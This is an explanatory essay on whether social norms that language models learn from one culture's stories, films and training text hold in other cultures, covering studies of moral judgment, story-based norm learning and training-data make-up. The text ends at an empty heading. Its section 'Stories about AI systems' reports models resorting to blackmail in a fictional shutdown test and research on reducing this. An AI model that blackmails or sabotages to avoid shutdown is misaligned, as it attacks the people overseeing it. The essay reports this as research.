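# Whether norms that AI models learn from one culture's stories hold when the models are used in another

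## What does it mean for a norm to transfer from one culture to another?

A large language model is a computer program that learns to produce text from an enormous body of existing writing. That writing contains many examples of social norms, such as people waiting their turn, haggling, bringing presents, returning borrowed tools, and being scolded when they fail to do these things. A model trained on it can answer questions about how to behave. People in many countries now ask the same few models these questions, although much of the text came from a handful of societies.

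Norm transfer means applying a norm learned from one society's texts to a situation in another. The term is neutral, since the norm may fit the second society well. The source culture is the society whose texts supplied most of what the model learned about the norm. The deployment culture is the society in which people receive the model's judgment or action. A mismatch occurs when the model's judgment departs from what people in the deployment culture accept.

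*The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of 9,261 everyday situations from 75 countries, built from a collection of country profiles called the Cultural Atlas. In one situation, a guest at a birthday party in Indonesia hands the host a wrapped gift. According to the profile, hosts there put the gift aside and open it later. A model whose training text mostly shows hosts opening gifts at once, to everyone's pleasure, may well recommend doing that.

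### What people do and what they approve of

A social norm is a group's shared expectation about what people should do in a situation, which the group usually backs with approval or disapproval. Rules against theft and promise-breaking are norms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) also includes rules about how close to stand to someone in conversation and how loudly to talk. People enforce norms with anything from a frown to violence, and children learn many of them without being deliberately taught.

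The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) sets out the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account of norms. On her account, people follow a social norm when they prefer to conform on condition that they hold two beliefs. One is that other people will in fact act in a certain way (an empirical expectation), and the other is that other people think one ought to act that way (a normative expectation). Brushing one's teeth in the morning is a habit rather than a norm in this sense, because most people would carry on if everybody else stopped.

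What people do can differ from what they approve of. Turnbull reported in 1972 that starving hunters among the Ik, a people of East Africa, went out alone so that nobody could expect a share of the catch. An observer counting acts of sharing would have found very few and might have concluded that the Ik had no norm of sharing, even though that norm was why the hunters went alone. In a study by Dawes, every landlord was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but they guessed that only half of other landlords would.

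Much of the evidence on language models compares a model's answers with people's ratings of how appropriate they find some act. The average of these private opinions is a decent stand-in for a norm, but the norm itself depends on what people believe about one another. A society of people like the landlords would look more permissive in a survey than its members think it is.

A norm is also narrower than a value. Someone can care a great deal about not giving offence and still wonder what to do when a colleague's plan is full of errors. If they follow the norm "Don't criticise people directly", they know not to confront the colleague about the errors.

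### Conventions and moral rules

People expect some of their own norms not to apply in other countries. Since the 1970s, the psychologist Elliot Turiel and his collaborators have tested for this by telling children about a small misdeed and asking whether it would still be wrong at another school or in another country, and whether it would be wrong if the teacher allowed it. Children who condemn pushing someone off a swing usually say it would be wrong in all these cases, but that wearing pyjamas to school would be fine wherever the rules allowed it. Turiel called the first rule moral and the second conventional, and held that moral rules concern harm, justice and rights. Most children draw this distinction by their fourth birthday, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*.

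Norm transfer would be much easier if every culture drew the line between moral rules and conventions in the same place. A model could then apply its moral rules in any country and would need to learn only the local conventions.

Richard Shweder, who studies culture and psychology, argued that cultures differ in what they treat as a moral offence. He and his colleagues interviewed orthodox Hindus in the Indian temple town of Bhubaneswar and Christians and Jews in Chicago. In one story, an eldest son gets a haircut and eats chicken the day after his father's death. The Americans saw nothing wrong with this, but the Hindus considered it a serious moral offence, though it had no obvious victim. Turiel and his colleagues replied that the father was a victim, because the Hindus believed the son's meal would deny the father's soul salvation. On this reading, both groups condemn harm but disagree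 about which acts cause it.

Haidt, Koller and Dias (1993), in *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?*, therefore asked people directly whether anyone was hurt. They interviewed 360 adults and children in Philadelphia and in two Brazilian cities, Porto Alegre and the poorer, less westernised Recife. In their stories a woman cuts up an old national flag to clean her bathroom, and a family eats its dog after a car has killed it. The interviewer then described one foreign country where people often do this and another where they never do, and asked whether both customs were OK. Anyone who called one of the customs bad was treating the rule as binding everywhere. Averaged over five such stories, adults did so this often:

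| City | Poorer adults | Better-off adults |
|---|---|---|
| Recife | 70% | 26% |
| Porto Alegre | 64% | 29% |
| Philadelphia | 63% | 14% |

Each figure comes from a group of thirty people, so the smaller gaps mean little. Without the answers in which someone saw harm or felt no offence, the gap between the classes is still large in every city.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Haidt and colleagues never asked whether the act would be all right if an authority permitted it, which is a central part of Turiel's test. Berniūnas and colleagues did ask this in two later studies, and they also found that people judged acts they called harmless to be morally wrong. The encyclopedia concludes that "the jury is still out" on whether Turiel's definition holds across cultures.

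The dispute is unsettled, but it matters for models because a model can correctly identify what people condemn and still be wrong about whether they think anyone should stop or punish it. None of the Philadelphia students thought this about the woman with the flag, but 63% of the poorer adults in Recife did. A model that learned the students' norms might correctly report that cutting up the flag offends people in Recife, but treat it as a matter of taste.

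### Countries as a stand-in for culture

Culture is harder to define than a norm. Liu, Gurevych and Korhonen's *Culturally Aware and Adapted NLP* reviews 127 publications on culture in language technology. Its working definition of culture is roughly the ideas, language and social practices that people in a society share and develop through their dealings with one another. Most of the publications it reviews separate cultures by country or standard language.

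The reasons are practical. Surveys and reference works mostly group people by country, so the human answers are already sorted that way, and a country's name fits easily into a question to a model. It is hard to see how else anyone could compare 75 places at once.

Treating a country as a single culture hides the variation within it. Class made more difference than city in the Brazilian and American interviews, and Haidt later wrote that variation within the two nations was much greater than variation between them. Liu and colleagues give the example of tofu pudding, which is typically sweet in the south of China and salty in the north. Grouping people by language has the same problem. People in Algeria and Saudi Arabia filled in the same Arabic questionnaire about everyday behaviour and gave different ratings. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) tested four models in *Large language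 models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, and none reproduced this difference. Individuals also disagree with their culture's norms, as Wainryb stresses in *Moral lives across cultures*, and they resist those norms and sometimes change them.

So a score for "Indonesia" usually measures how well a model's advice agrees with a written profile or a survey average, and a particular Indonesian may still find that advice odd.

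### How a norm gets into a model

A narrative is a text that tells what particular people did and what followed, such as a novel, a folktale, a film script or someone's account of a wedding. Readers have to work out a narrative's rules from events, such as a host going quiet when a guest arrives an hour late, whereas an etiquette guide states its rules outright.

A model learns from stories mainly during pretraining, the first stage of training. The model predicts the next word of a passage from a very large collection of text, and training then adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, to make the real word more likely next time. Nobody labels the norms in the collection by society. If hosts in the text mostly open presents right away, the model will probably write hosts who do the same.

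Post-training comes later and shapes how the model answers. Developers supply example answers, collect ratings of the model's replies, or train it to follow written principles. The people who write the examples and principles or rate the replies have their own norms, which the model can learn at this stage.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Developers use it during post-training, and other people use it to adapt a finished model to some purpose. Arif and colleagues, for instance, fine-tuned three models on sample answers to situations from 67 countries and held back eight other countries for testing.

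Prompting does not change a model's weights. The prompt is the text the model receives when it is used: the user's question, often instructions from the developer, and sometimes documents that a search program has fetched. Cultural prompting means telling the model in the prompt which country or culture to answer for. A model's default profile is the pattern of judgments it produces when the prompt names no country or culture. In three of the four models that Eriksson and colleagues tested, the default profile was closer to the model's own estimates for the United States than to its estimates for any of the other 89 societies.

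### Three ways to go wrong abroad

Suppose the model's advice to the Indonesian host is to open the present on the spot. The model could have arrived at this advice in at least three ways, and we can't tell which from the advice alone.

The model may never have learned the norm. Perhaps very little of its training text described Indonesian parties, or nobody in that text brought a present. In that case, mentioning Indonesia in the question will not help much, because the model has no learned norm to apply.

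The model may also have learned the norm and still answered from its default profile. "Learned" and "knows" here mean only that the model gives the right answer when asked in some fair way. The host may have written in English without saying where the party was, or may have said where it was and still received the usual answer.

The last possibility is that a false claim in the prompt leads the model to answer against a norm it has learned. For example, the host may have read somewhere that Indonesians open gifts immediately and say so in the question, or a fetched web page may contain the claim, and the model then repeats it. Arif and colleagues found this failure to be common in the three models they studied, which mostly returned to the right answer once the researchers blocked the false claim inside the model.

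Researchers can tell these failures apart by asking about the same situation with no country named, with the country named, and with the country named plus a true or false statement of the norm. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. If the model never learned the norm, it needs more training material or a prompt that states the norm. Naming the country may be enough to change a default. Training a model to keep to a norm it has learned when a user contradicts it is less straightforward, because the user may be right. An Indonesian whose family always opens presents at once is a better source on that party than a country profile, and Arif and colleagues warn that a model trained to resist false claims can dismiss people who describe a real custom of their own community.

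### What an overall score can hide

Suppose the source culture and the deployment culture agree about 80 of 100 situations and disagree about the other 20. A model that has learned the source culture's norms perfectly and repeats them everywhere will score 100% in the source culture and 80% in the deployment culture. The 80% is misleading as a measure of transfer, because all the correct answers come from situations where the two cultures expect the same thing and the model doesn't have to adapt. The model scores 0% on the 20 situations that test transfer, whereas random guessing would get about ten of them right if each question had two options.

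More generally, let *s* be the share of situations on which the societies agree, *a* the model's accuracy on those, and *d* its accuracy on the rest. Then

overall accuracy = *s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *d*.

If two societies agree on 80 situations in 100 (*s* = 0.8), a model that copies the first society's norms without adapting to the second loses 20 points. If they agree on 95, the same model loses five points and scores 95%.

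The overall score can even rank two models in the wrong order. If a second model got 60 of the 80 shared situations and 15 of the 20 disputed ones right in the deployment culture, it would score 75%, five points below the copying model, even though only the second model has adapted to that culture.

Arif and colleagues found a similar pattern when they gave three models two-option questions without naming a country. The models still picked the locally documented behaviour 70 to 78% of the time. Because the questions gave no location, this score mostly reflects how often the models' default answer happened to fit the local norm. The format also raised the score, because one of the two options was always right. When the same models had to write their own advice, again with no country named, only 40 to 52% of it fitted the local norm.

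Ratings on a scale can also hide the problem. In many societies, laughing suits a party better than a funeral, so a model can rank situations well within each society by relying on what societies have in common. The models that Eriksson and colleagues tested were much better at ranking situations within a society than at telling societies apart. To see whether a model adapts, a tester has to survey people in both societies, find the situations they disagree about, and score the model on those separately.

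## What does a language model take from a story?

Pretraining can turn descriptions of what people do into something that works like a rule. For example, a model trained on many descriptions of parties may tell an Indonesian host to open a present at once, even if its training data never included a rule about presents.

### From the next word to a norm

*Moral Stories* is a collection of 12,000 short English narratives about everyday dilemmas. Leteno, Proskurina and colleagues (2025) translated it into French as *HISTOIRESMORALES*. In one story, Amy wants money to go shopping with friends and notices her father's wallet on the table. In one ending, she asks him for money and he gives her some. In the other, she takes it from the wallet, and he finds out and punishes her.

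Suppose a model in pretraining is given the second ending up to "her father finds out and". It assigns a probability to every possible next word. If it assigns probability *p* to the actual next word, "punishes", its error on that word is −ln *p*, which is about 3.0 when *p* is 0.05 and 0.7 when *p* is 0.5. Training then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. One adjustment has almost no effect, but a large collection contains many stories in which somebody takes something without asking and somebody else gets angry. These stories share few exact phrases, but the model can reduce its error on all of them if its weights come to link taking without asking with anger, regardless of the object or its owner.

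Stories give a language model several kinds of evidence about norms. The order of events shows what usually follows what, as when a visitor arrives and the host puts the kettle on. Other characters' reactions show which acts earn thanks and which cause trouble. The narrator's choice of words can also convey judgment, since "took" and "stole" can describe the same act, but "stole" marks it as wrong.

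A model can also learn about norms from what a narrator explains. If she says why a guest kept his shoes on, guests in that place probably take them off. If she mentions a row of shoes by the door without comment, the shoes were nothing unusual. But a narrator explains only what her readers would find odd, and *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (Rettberg and Wigers, 2025) points out that storytellers have a particular audience in mind. A novelist writing for people at home and a travel writer describing the same house for foreigners will comment on different things. The model learns from both, often with nothing in the text to show which audience the comments were written for.

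Learning what people approve of is different from learning what they will do next. Leteno and colleagues measured the difference with perplexity, a standard gauge of how unexpected a passage is to a model. For a passage of *N* tokens (words or pieces of words),

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ),

where *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the *i*-th token. They compared the moral and immoral versions of each story, using a small open model from the French company Mistral. The moral version was the more expected one in 46% of the English stories and 49% of the French ones, which is close to a coin toss. When they described the situation and asked the same model to choose between the two acts, it chose the moral one 94% of the time in English and 84% in French.

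These results are compatible if the model has learned that people do both things but that others approve of only one. Stating the norm in the question made little difference, since the model still chose the moral act 92% and 83% of the time without it. However, Mistral's developers had already trained this version to follow instructions, so its choices reflect more than the stories in its pretraining.

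The even split in perplexity was also easy to change. Leteno and colleagues trained the base version of the model on pairs of acts, marking one act in each pair as preferred. After 840 pairs, the model assigned a higher probability to the preferred kind of act almost every time, whether they had marked the moral acts or the immoral ones.

### What stories leave out

Stories rarely describe people waiting for a bus in good order. They usually start when something goes wrong, such as someone pushing into the queue. *Plotto*, a 1928 handbook that offers writers thousands of plot ideas, is based on the principle that conflict results when a purpose meets an obstacle. Anyone who estimated how common murder is by counting the acts in crime novels would therefore greatly overestimate it.

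Characters' reactions correct much of this, because a murder in a novel usually brings grief, police and an arrest. A story can teach a norm very well by showing someone break it, but it teaches much less about a norm that every character keeps. If guests in some town always leave a little food on the plate, local novelists may describe a hundred dinners without mentioning it. *Learning Norms from Stories* (Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2019) says that ordinary fiction is hard to use as teaching material because authors often assume that readers already know the norms. The norms left out for this reason are likely to be the ones a foreigner needs.

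Genre can also reverse the usual consequences of an action. *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives* (Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of *Zork*, a text adventure in which the player earns points while breaking into somebody's house and stealing things. A system that learned only from the score would learn to favor burglary.

### Teaching norms with stories on purpose

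Researchers tried to teach machines norms through stories well before today's chatbots. In *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents*, Riedl and Harrison (2016) proposed that a system able to understand stories could "learn the values tacitly held by the culture from which the stories originate". They used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by collecting rewards, and their program gained rewards for acting as well-behaved characters do and lost them for acting otherwise. Riedl intended the link to one culture, saying in Popular Science's *How Can We Teach Morals To Robots?* that AI "has to be enculturated to adopt the values of a particular society".

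Riedl and Harrison collected their stories from online workers, which was expensive. With Frazier and others, they later used a ready-made source, *Goofus & Gallant*, a long-running comic strip in the American children's magazine *Highlights*. Its two characters face the same everyday situation. Gallant always behaves properly and Goofus never does, so each panel is already labeled as proper or improper behavior. Frazier and colleagues used only strips from 1995 to 2017, because the strip's idea of good manners had changed over the decades. They replaced the characters' names with pronouns and trained four classifiers on half of the resulting 1,387 sentences to tell Gallant's acts from Goofus's.

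Two of the classifiers, BiLSTM and DPCNN, were older kinds of neural network. The other two, BERT and XLNet, were early language models already trained on large amounts of text. Frazier and colleagues tested all four on the other half of the comic and then on two new tasks, one using plot ideas from *Plotto* and the other using events from fan summaries of science fiction such as *Star Trek* and *Star Wars*. They tested the classifiers on each new task before and after further training on some labelled examples from that task. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

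| Classifier | Comic | *Plotto*, no further training | *Plotto*, further training | Science fiction, no further training | Science fiction, further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM | 69 | 64 | 74 | 51 | 64 |
| DPCNN | 75 | 53 | 75 | 52 | 65 |
| BERT | 91 | 74 | 84 | 65 | 87 |
| XLNet | 85 | 54 | 84 | 73 | 84 |

Twenty people who tried the comic task matched the strip's labels only 82% of the time, and BERT did better. BERT may have learned habits of the strip's writers as well as norms.

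BERT's 74% on *Plotto* is about what a program would score by always giving the most common label, since the other scores that Frazier and colleagues report imply that about three quarters of the plot ideas had that label. BERT had still learned something useful, because its answers correlated with the correct ones at 0.34, where zero means no better than chance. XLNet's 73% on science fiction is better evidence of transfer, because the more common label there covered only about 63% of the events.

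None of these tests involved a second culture. Frazier and colleagues describe the comic's values as American, and they had workers in the United States label the new material. They had also removed more than 500 *Plotto* entries by hand, including openly racist and misogynistic ones, so they had to edit the norms of 1928 even for modern readers in the same country.

The labelling hid further differences. Workers had to consider whether an act would be surprising, which is closer to what people expect others to do than to what they approve of. Frazier and colleagues then dropped the sentences that workers disagreed on, removing 38% of the remaining *Plotto* entries and 44% of the science fiction events. A reader from another society would be most likely to judge differently in disputed cases like these.

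Later work moved from classifying acts to restraining them. Ammanabrolu and colleagues built a game-playing program that used a model trained on 1.7 million everyday moral judgments, some of them from *Moral Stories*. Across 25 text adventures, the program committed 25% fewer harmful acts than strong earlier systems and played slightly better. The measure of harm was uncertain, however, because online workers who judged a sample of the game scenes in context agreed with the benchmark about whether an act was good or bad only 67% of the time.

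### Moving the stories to France

The French version of *Moral Stories* shows what translators have to change when they adapt stories for another country. Leteno and colleagues translated the stories with GPT-3.5. When they simply asked for a translation, the model kept the name John and had him tip an employee one dollar. After they added instructions and corrected examples, it changed the name to Jean and the tip to one euro. In their guidelines, they replaced a baseball game with a tennis tournament, and an annotator pointed out that people in France usually say "origine" where the English story used "race".

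In the English story, "it's expected" for owners to keep their pets on a leash. GPT-3.5 translated this as "il est recommandé", which the annotator corrected to "il est attendu" because a recommendation is weaker than an expectation. Such an error changes the norm the story teaches without changing the plot.

Four French annotators then judged 500 of the norms and the moral and immoral acts that went with them. They accepted 98% of the norms as suitable for France. A majority of the annotators disagreed with the label on 1% of the moral acts and 4.2% of the immoral ones, and they split evenly on another 7.2% of the immoral acts.

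This could suggest that the norms in English-language stories hold in other cultures, at least in France. But the annotators could judge only the norms in the English collection, and many of those are very general, such as not stealing from one's parents. Translation changed some details but not the situations themselves. Jean's currency became the euro, for example, but he still tips the employee for helping him. A collection written by French writers might include situations that the English-speaking writers didn't think of. Leteno and colleagues acknowledge that American and French norms differ strongly on matters that never come up in the stories, such as carrying weapons. They also had few annotators, and most of the students who worked on the project studied computer science.

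### Stories about AI systems

Developers now use stories to shape how their models behave, and the most detailed account comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In 2025, Anthropic found that models from several companies sometimes resorted to blackmail in a fictional test in which an engineer was about to shut them down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, attribute this largely to a gap in post-training. Claude's safety training at that time consisted mostly of conversations, with very few cases in which the model acted on its own using software tools. They think that in situations this training didn't cover, the model continued the test as if it were the opening of a dramatic story, and behaved like the AI characters in the science fiction in its training data. In a related test, Claude misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name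 other than Claude.

Kutasov and colleagues tried to change those expectations with more stories. They had a model write fiction about AI systems that behave in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written statement of how Claude should act. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail. Further training on 14 million tokens of this fiction reduced misbehaviour, and a larger mixture of stories and documents about the constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

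Another batch of about 12,000 stories also showed why the AI character acted, by describing what it thought and felt as it set a boundary or stayed calm in a difficult conversation. Adding them to the earlier material reduced misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. In a separate experiment with transcripts, training on about 10,000 examples in which the assistant simply did the right thing reduced misbehaviour from 22% to 15%, while the best set of examples in which it also explained its ethical reasons reduced it to about 3%. The *Goofus & Gallant* material that Frazier and colleagues used showed what the characters did but not why.

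Kutasov and colleagues don't know which ingredient of the stories produced the effect, and think any stories about kind and ethical AI might have been enough. Seven months later, also writing for Anthropic, Lindsey (2026) was more cautious about such methods in general. He observed in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

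The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues also found that training on close copies of a test did little to improve behaviour elsewhere. Their successes show that a model can apply a lesson from a story to a very different task. But the tasks involved blackmail, sabotage and framing people for crimes, which few societies allow. It is harder to say whether a story set in one country can teach a model how to behave at a party in another, because the right behaviour may differ between the two.

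### Do models draw the lessons local readers draw?

Readers can take different lessons from the same story. In Aesop's fable, an ant that has worked all summer refuses to share its food with a grasshopper that has not. One reader may conclude that hard work pays off, while another may conclude that those who have plenty should share. Wu and Piper (2026) give this example in *Lessons Without Borders?* and then test whether models reproduce the differences between readers in different countries.

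One study used Wikipedia plot summaries of 14 novels, one from each of 14 countries with different main languages. The novels included Egypt's *Azazel*, Japan's *The Woman in the Dunes* and Korea's *The Hen Who Dreamed She Could Fly*. Each summary was machine-translated so that it was available in all 14 languages, which made 196 passages. Three people from the country matched to each passage's language read it and wrote down its moral, giving 588 human morals. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and five smaller models were given the same task and told to imagine being a native speaker who grew up in that country.

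To compare two morals, Wu and Piper used programs that turn each sentence into a list of numbers, or vector, so that sentences with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The similarity of two vectors **a** and **b** is the cosine of the angle between them,

similarity = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|),

which is 1 when they point the same way. Two human morals for the same story had a similarity of about .42 if their writers used different languages. If the writers shared a language, the similarity was higher by .011 (*p* = .054).

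That difference is tiny, less than a tenth of the standard deviation in similarity between pairs of people who shared a language (about .15). In this experiment, knowing a reader's country barely helps predict which moral they will write. The *p* of .054 also narrowly misses the usual .05 threshold for statistical significance. Wu and Piper's appendix reports a difference of .010 with a *p* of .005, which is stronger evidence of a difference that is still tiny. Some of the difference may also come from the languages rather than the cultures.

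GPT-4o's and Gemini's answers were more similar to the human readers' answers than the readers' answers were to one another. The average similarity was .43 between two people writing in the same language and about .47 between a person and either model. The smaller models scored lower than people, at .34 to .40. Wu and Piper suggest that the two large models give something like the average human answer, which would explain their higher scores. If readers' answers scatter independently around a common centre, the average squared distance between two readers is twice that between a reader and the centre. A model that always gives the central answer will therefore be closer to each reader, on average, than another reader is, even though it shows none of the readers' variety.

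Wu and Piper found the lack of variety when they compared the morals each model wrote in different languages. Gemini's morals had a similarity of .57 and GPT-4o's .68, compared with about .42 for people's. For one story, 12 of GPT-4o's 14 morals included the word "justice". For the Korean novel, GPT-4o wrote about love and self-sacrifice in both Hungarian and Japanese, whereas a German reader wrote that fate takes strange paths. According to the appendix figures, all five smaller models were also more uniform than people, although the main text describes two of them as more varied.

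Wu and Piper interpret this as a loss of cultural difference, but their human data make that hard to establish. Answers from two people who share a language differ nearly as much as answers from two people who don't, so almost all the human variety is between individuals. A model that gave one good answer, translated into 14 languages, would look far too uniform on this test even if the 14 cultures agreed completely. The experiment does show that a model gives one reader's answer where a group of people would give several.

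In a further survey, people from the same 14 countries read one of five stories and chose which of two morals they preferred, making more than 2,100 choices in total. They strongly preferred morals written for the story they had read, and slightly preferred those written by people from their own country. But they preferred GPT-4o's morals to human ones in every comparison, even when the human morals came from their own country.

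GPT-4o did well when judged by what people in the deployment culture accept. The survey may partly have measured fluency, as Wu and Piper recognise, because people often prefer fluent machine-written text when they don't know its source. It still shows that the same answer can be acceptable everywhere.

For the last analysis, GPT-4o and Gemini sorted the morals by the values they expressed, using the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of ten basic human values. GPT-4o found none of the ten values in 36% of the human morals, compared with 3% of those that the two models had written. Gemini assigned values much more often but produced the same pattern, at 5% and 0.1%. The models' morals tended to express common values such as security and benevolence, and less often expressed rarer ones such as power, achievement and hedonism. Earlier surveys suggest that this could matter, since most societies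 rank benevolence near the top and differ more in how much they endorse values like power.

Different instructions could explain some of this pattern. Wu and Piper told the models to reflect values that are "important and widely accepted in your culture", while the human readers had to write down the story's central lesson. A person given the models' instructions might also have written less about fate and more about kindness.

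### Familiar lessons and familiar plots

In *Same Lesson, Different Story*, Alshaalan, Albaker and colleagues (2026) started with proverbs, which carry a lesson, and had four open models write about 13,000 short stories from them. They collected 414 proverbs with equivalents or translations across 15 languages. An Arabic proverb says that someone who doesn't know a falcon will roast it, and its English equivalent says that you never miss the water till the well runs dry. Both are about failing to value what one has, but the Arabic one relies on the falcon's prestige. The models wrote some stories from a proverb's original wording and others from a translation.

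The moral usually stayed the same when a proverb was translated, but the characters and setting often changed. A model given the Arabic saying that the dogs bark and the caravan moves on wrote about a man called Ahmed leading a caravan through the desert. When given the German version, it wrote about a romance writer who ignores distractions. Another Arabic proverb led to a story about a granddaughter and her grandparents coping with illness, while a translation of it led to one about a girl and a local football team. The moral of both stories is that good can come of misfortune, but only the family story shows what a granddaughter does for her grandparents. A reader looking for norms would learn more from that detail than from the moral.

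Different models also wrote similar stories, with average similarities between .78 and .88. Alshaalan and colleagues did not ask people from the cultures concerned whether the stories seemed true to life. Since a model rarely writes the same story twice, some of the changes in character would probably have appeared without translation.

Rettberg and Wigers gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, prompts that specified only a nationality. They asked for a "potential" American story, Norwegian story, Angolan story and so on, 50 times for each of 236 countries. Nearly all of the 11,800 stories had the same plot. The hero lives in or returns to a small town or village and finds that people have lost touch with their traditions or face an outside threat. The hero then organises a community event, and the place revives. In one story for Ghana, young people absorbed in their smartphones have forgotten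 the old dances, and a festival brings the dances back. Norwegian heroines consult forest spirits before organising the event. Some Indian heroes want to leave the village for an education, but many of them return.

The local colour came from familiar symbols, such as fjords for Norway and olive trees for both Israel and Palestine. Rettberg and Wigers argue that the model portrays most countries from the outside, as a tourist might, and that the shared plot is itself a form of bias. Little can be learned from such plots about norms that depend on how a conflict unfolds, because romance is almost absent and quarrels are minor and soon resolved.

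Rettberg and Wigers tested one small model with one very short prompt, and most of the stories were in English. They read the American, Norwegian, Israeli and Palestinian stories closely and sampled many of the others. They note that a writer who works with a model through several drafts can get much more interesting results.

They also point out that post-training teaches models to refuse requests involving harassment, hate or sexual exploitation, which are common subjects in novels. This may be one reason the generated stories are so gentle when human stories are full of wrongdoing. GPT-4o mini was almost certainly trained on text about feuds, affairs and murders from many countries, so its stories about village festivals are a poor guide to the answers it could give to direct questions about those countries' norms.

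## Whose stories are in the training text, and can judgments be traced to them?

Nobody outside the companies knows exactly which texts the most widely used models learned from. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each decide what to reveal about their training data. OpenAI has not published the make-up of GPT-4's training data, and Rettberg and Wigers found only a very vague description of the data behind the model that wrote their village-festival stories. Developers can't always trace an answer to its source either. Anthropic says it does not know which training data cause the differences it sees between languages.

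Most of the available figures are old. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, put the English share of the training text at about 93% for OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020. *Do You Know About My Nation?* (2025) gives 90% for Meta's Llama 2 and reports that 8% of the training data for the later Llama 3 was multilingual.

When a developer doesn't disclose what is in its training text, researchers can let the model write freely and count the languages it produces. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026) uses this method, but only on models that have only been pretrained, so the method doesn't help much with a finished assistant such as ChatGPT.

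### What the open collections contain

A few developers publish all their training text. The Allen Institute for AI does so for its OLMo models, so researchers who want to trace a model's answers mostly use those. Other groups publish large collections that anyone can train on.

Most of this text comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that archives billions of web pages. FineWeb, an open collection of English text from crawls made between 2013 and 2025, has over 15 trillion tokens. Its companion for other languages, FineWeb-2, has over 3 trillion words in 1,868 combinations of language and script. Tokens and words are different units, but there is probably still more English text than text in all the other languages combined. Neither collection sorts its pages by country, so an English-language story could come from Nigeria or Britain.

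Some text that seems to express the views of a country's people expresses those of its government. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) reports 118 million state media articles in these two collections. An older English web collection, C4, leans heavily towards Wikipedia, patents and American news, according to the review *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026).

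It is harder to find out how much of the text is narrative. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) lists seven parts in the pretraining collection for OLMo 2: general web pages, academic papers, technical papers from a preprint server, mathematical web pages, mathematical proofs and code, encyclopedia-style pages, and computer code. No part is labeled "fiction", "subtitles" or "forum posts", so any novels or film dialogue are probably among the web pages. *Investigating ReLoRA* (2025) notes that Dolma, the English collection behind the first OLMo, includes social media and out-of-copyright books. These books are mostly old, so they depict older manners.

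Forum posts could strongly influence the norms a model learns. On Reddit's "Am I the Asshole", people describe a quarrel they were part of and strangers decide who was in the wrong, so each post is a short story with a verdict attached. But the labels on the open collections don't show how many such posts a model has learned from. Social media posts also come disproportionately from young people in Western countries, which is one reason Rai, Zaveri and colleagues (2025) chose films for *Social Norms in Cinema*.

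Spelling gives a rough idea of whose English the collections contain. Nayeem and Rafiei compiled 1,813 pairs of American and British forms and counted how often each appeared in six pretraining collections. American spellings made up 73% of the matches in Wikipedia and 75 to 77% in the web and mixed collections. The share was highest, at 87%, in BookCorpus, a collection of novels from 2015. This suggests that the fiction is more American than the other collections, although a writer in Jakarta may well use American spelling in a story about Jakarta.

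### Different films, different norms

The nationality of the stories matters much only if stories from different cultures teach different norms. Rai and colleagues tested this with the English subtitles of 2,697 Hollywood films and 2,738 films from Bollywood, the mainly Hindi-language industry in Mumbai, all released after 1990. They searched for "shame", "pride" and related words like "ashamed" and "proud", kept the lines around each match, and threw out stock phrases such as "what a shame". People enforce norms by using shame to punish breaches and pride to reward good conduct.

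The Bollywood films had 5,409 passages about shame, and the Hollywood films had 1,221. Bollywood's subtitles were slightly longer in total, but after allowing for that, shame came up about four times as often in them. Pride was equally common in both.

GPT-4 then recorded who felt the emotion in each passage and why. In Bollywood, shame was more often about disrespect, sexual behaviour, or a departure from gender roles or family norms. In Hollywood, it was more often about poverty, incompetence, causing harm, or failing to take responsibility. The reasons included giving birth to a girl in Bollywood and not returning calls after intimacy in Hollywood. Shame was associated with "you" in Bollywood, where characters tend to shame each other, and with "I" in Hollywood, where they tend to feel ashamed of themselves. In both industries, women were shamed mainly over sexuality and men mainly over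 incompetence.

Some of the difference may come from the method. The Bollywood lines are translations, and a translator can use "shame" for a Hindi word with a wider meaning. GPT-4's instructions for Bollywood described it as studying Indian society and included a worked example about parents who can't marry off their daughters, which could have steered it towards such themes. An Indian annotator rejected 11% of the Bollywood reasons in a sample, while an American annotator rejected 2% of the Hollywood ones.

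A passage about shame also doesn't show whether the film endorses it. In the dialogue behind that worked example, one character would rather see the girls dead than beg other families to marry them, and another refuses to allow such a sin. Rai and colleagues record the reason for the shame, but the film may well reject that reason. A model trained on the scene would learn from the objection too.

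Khadilkar, KhudaBukhsh and Mitchell had earlier compared 70 years of Bollywood and Hollywood dialogue in *Gender Bias, Social Bias and Representation* (2021). They assumed that popular films reflect social norms in some form. Rai and colleagues accept this but warn that films exaggerate and that neither country has a single culture. Neither study tested what a model learns from the films. A model may know many Bollywood films mainly from plot summaries on English Wikipedia, which leave out most of the scolding in the dialogue. *Is It Bad to Work All the Time?* (2025) took its foreign film plots from the same source.

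### Counting what occurs together

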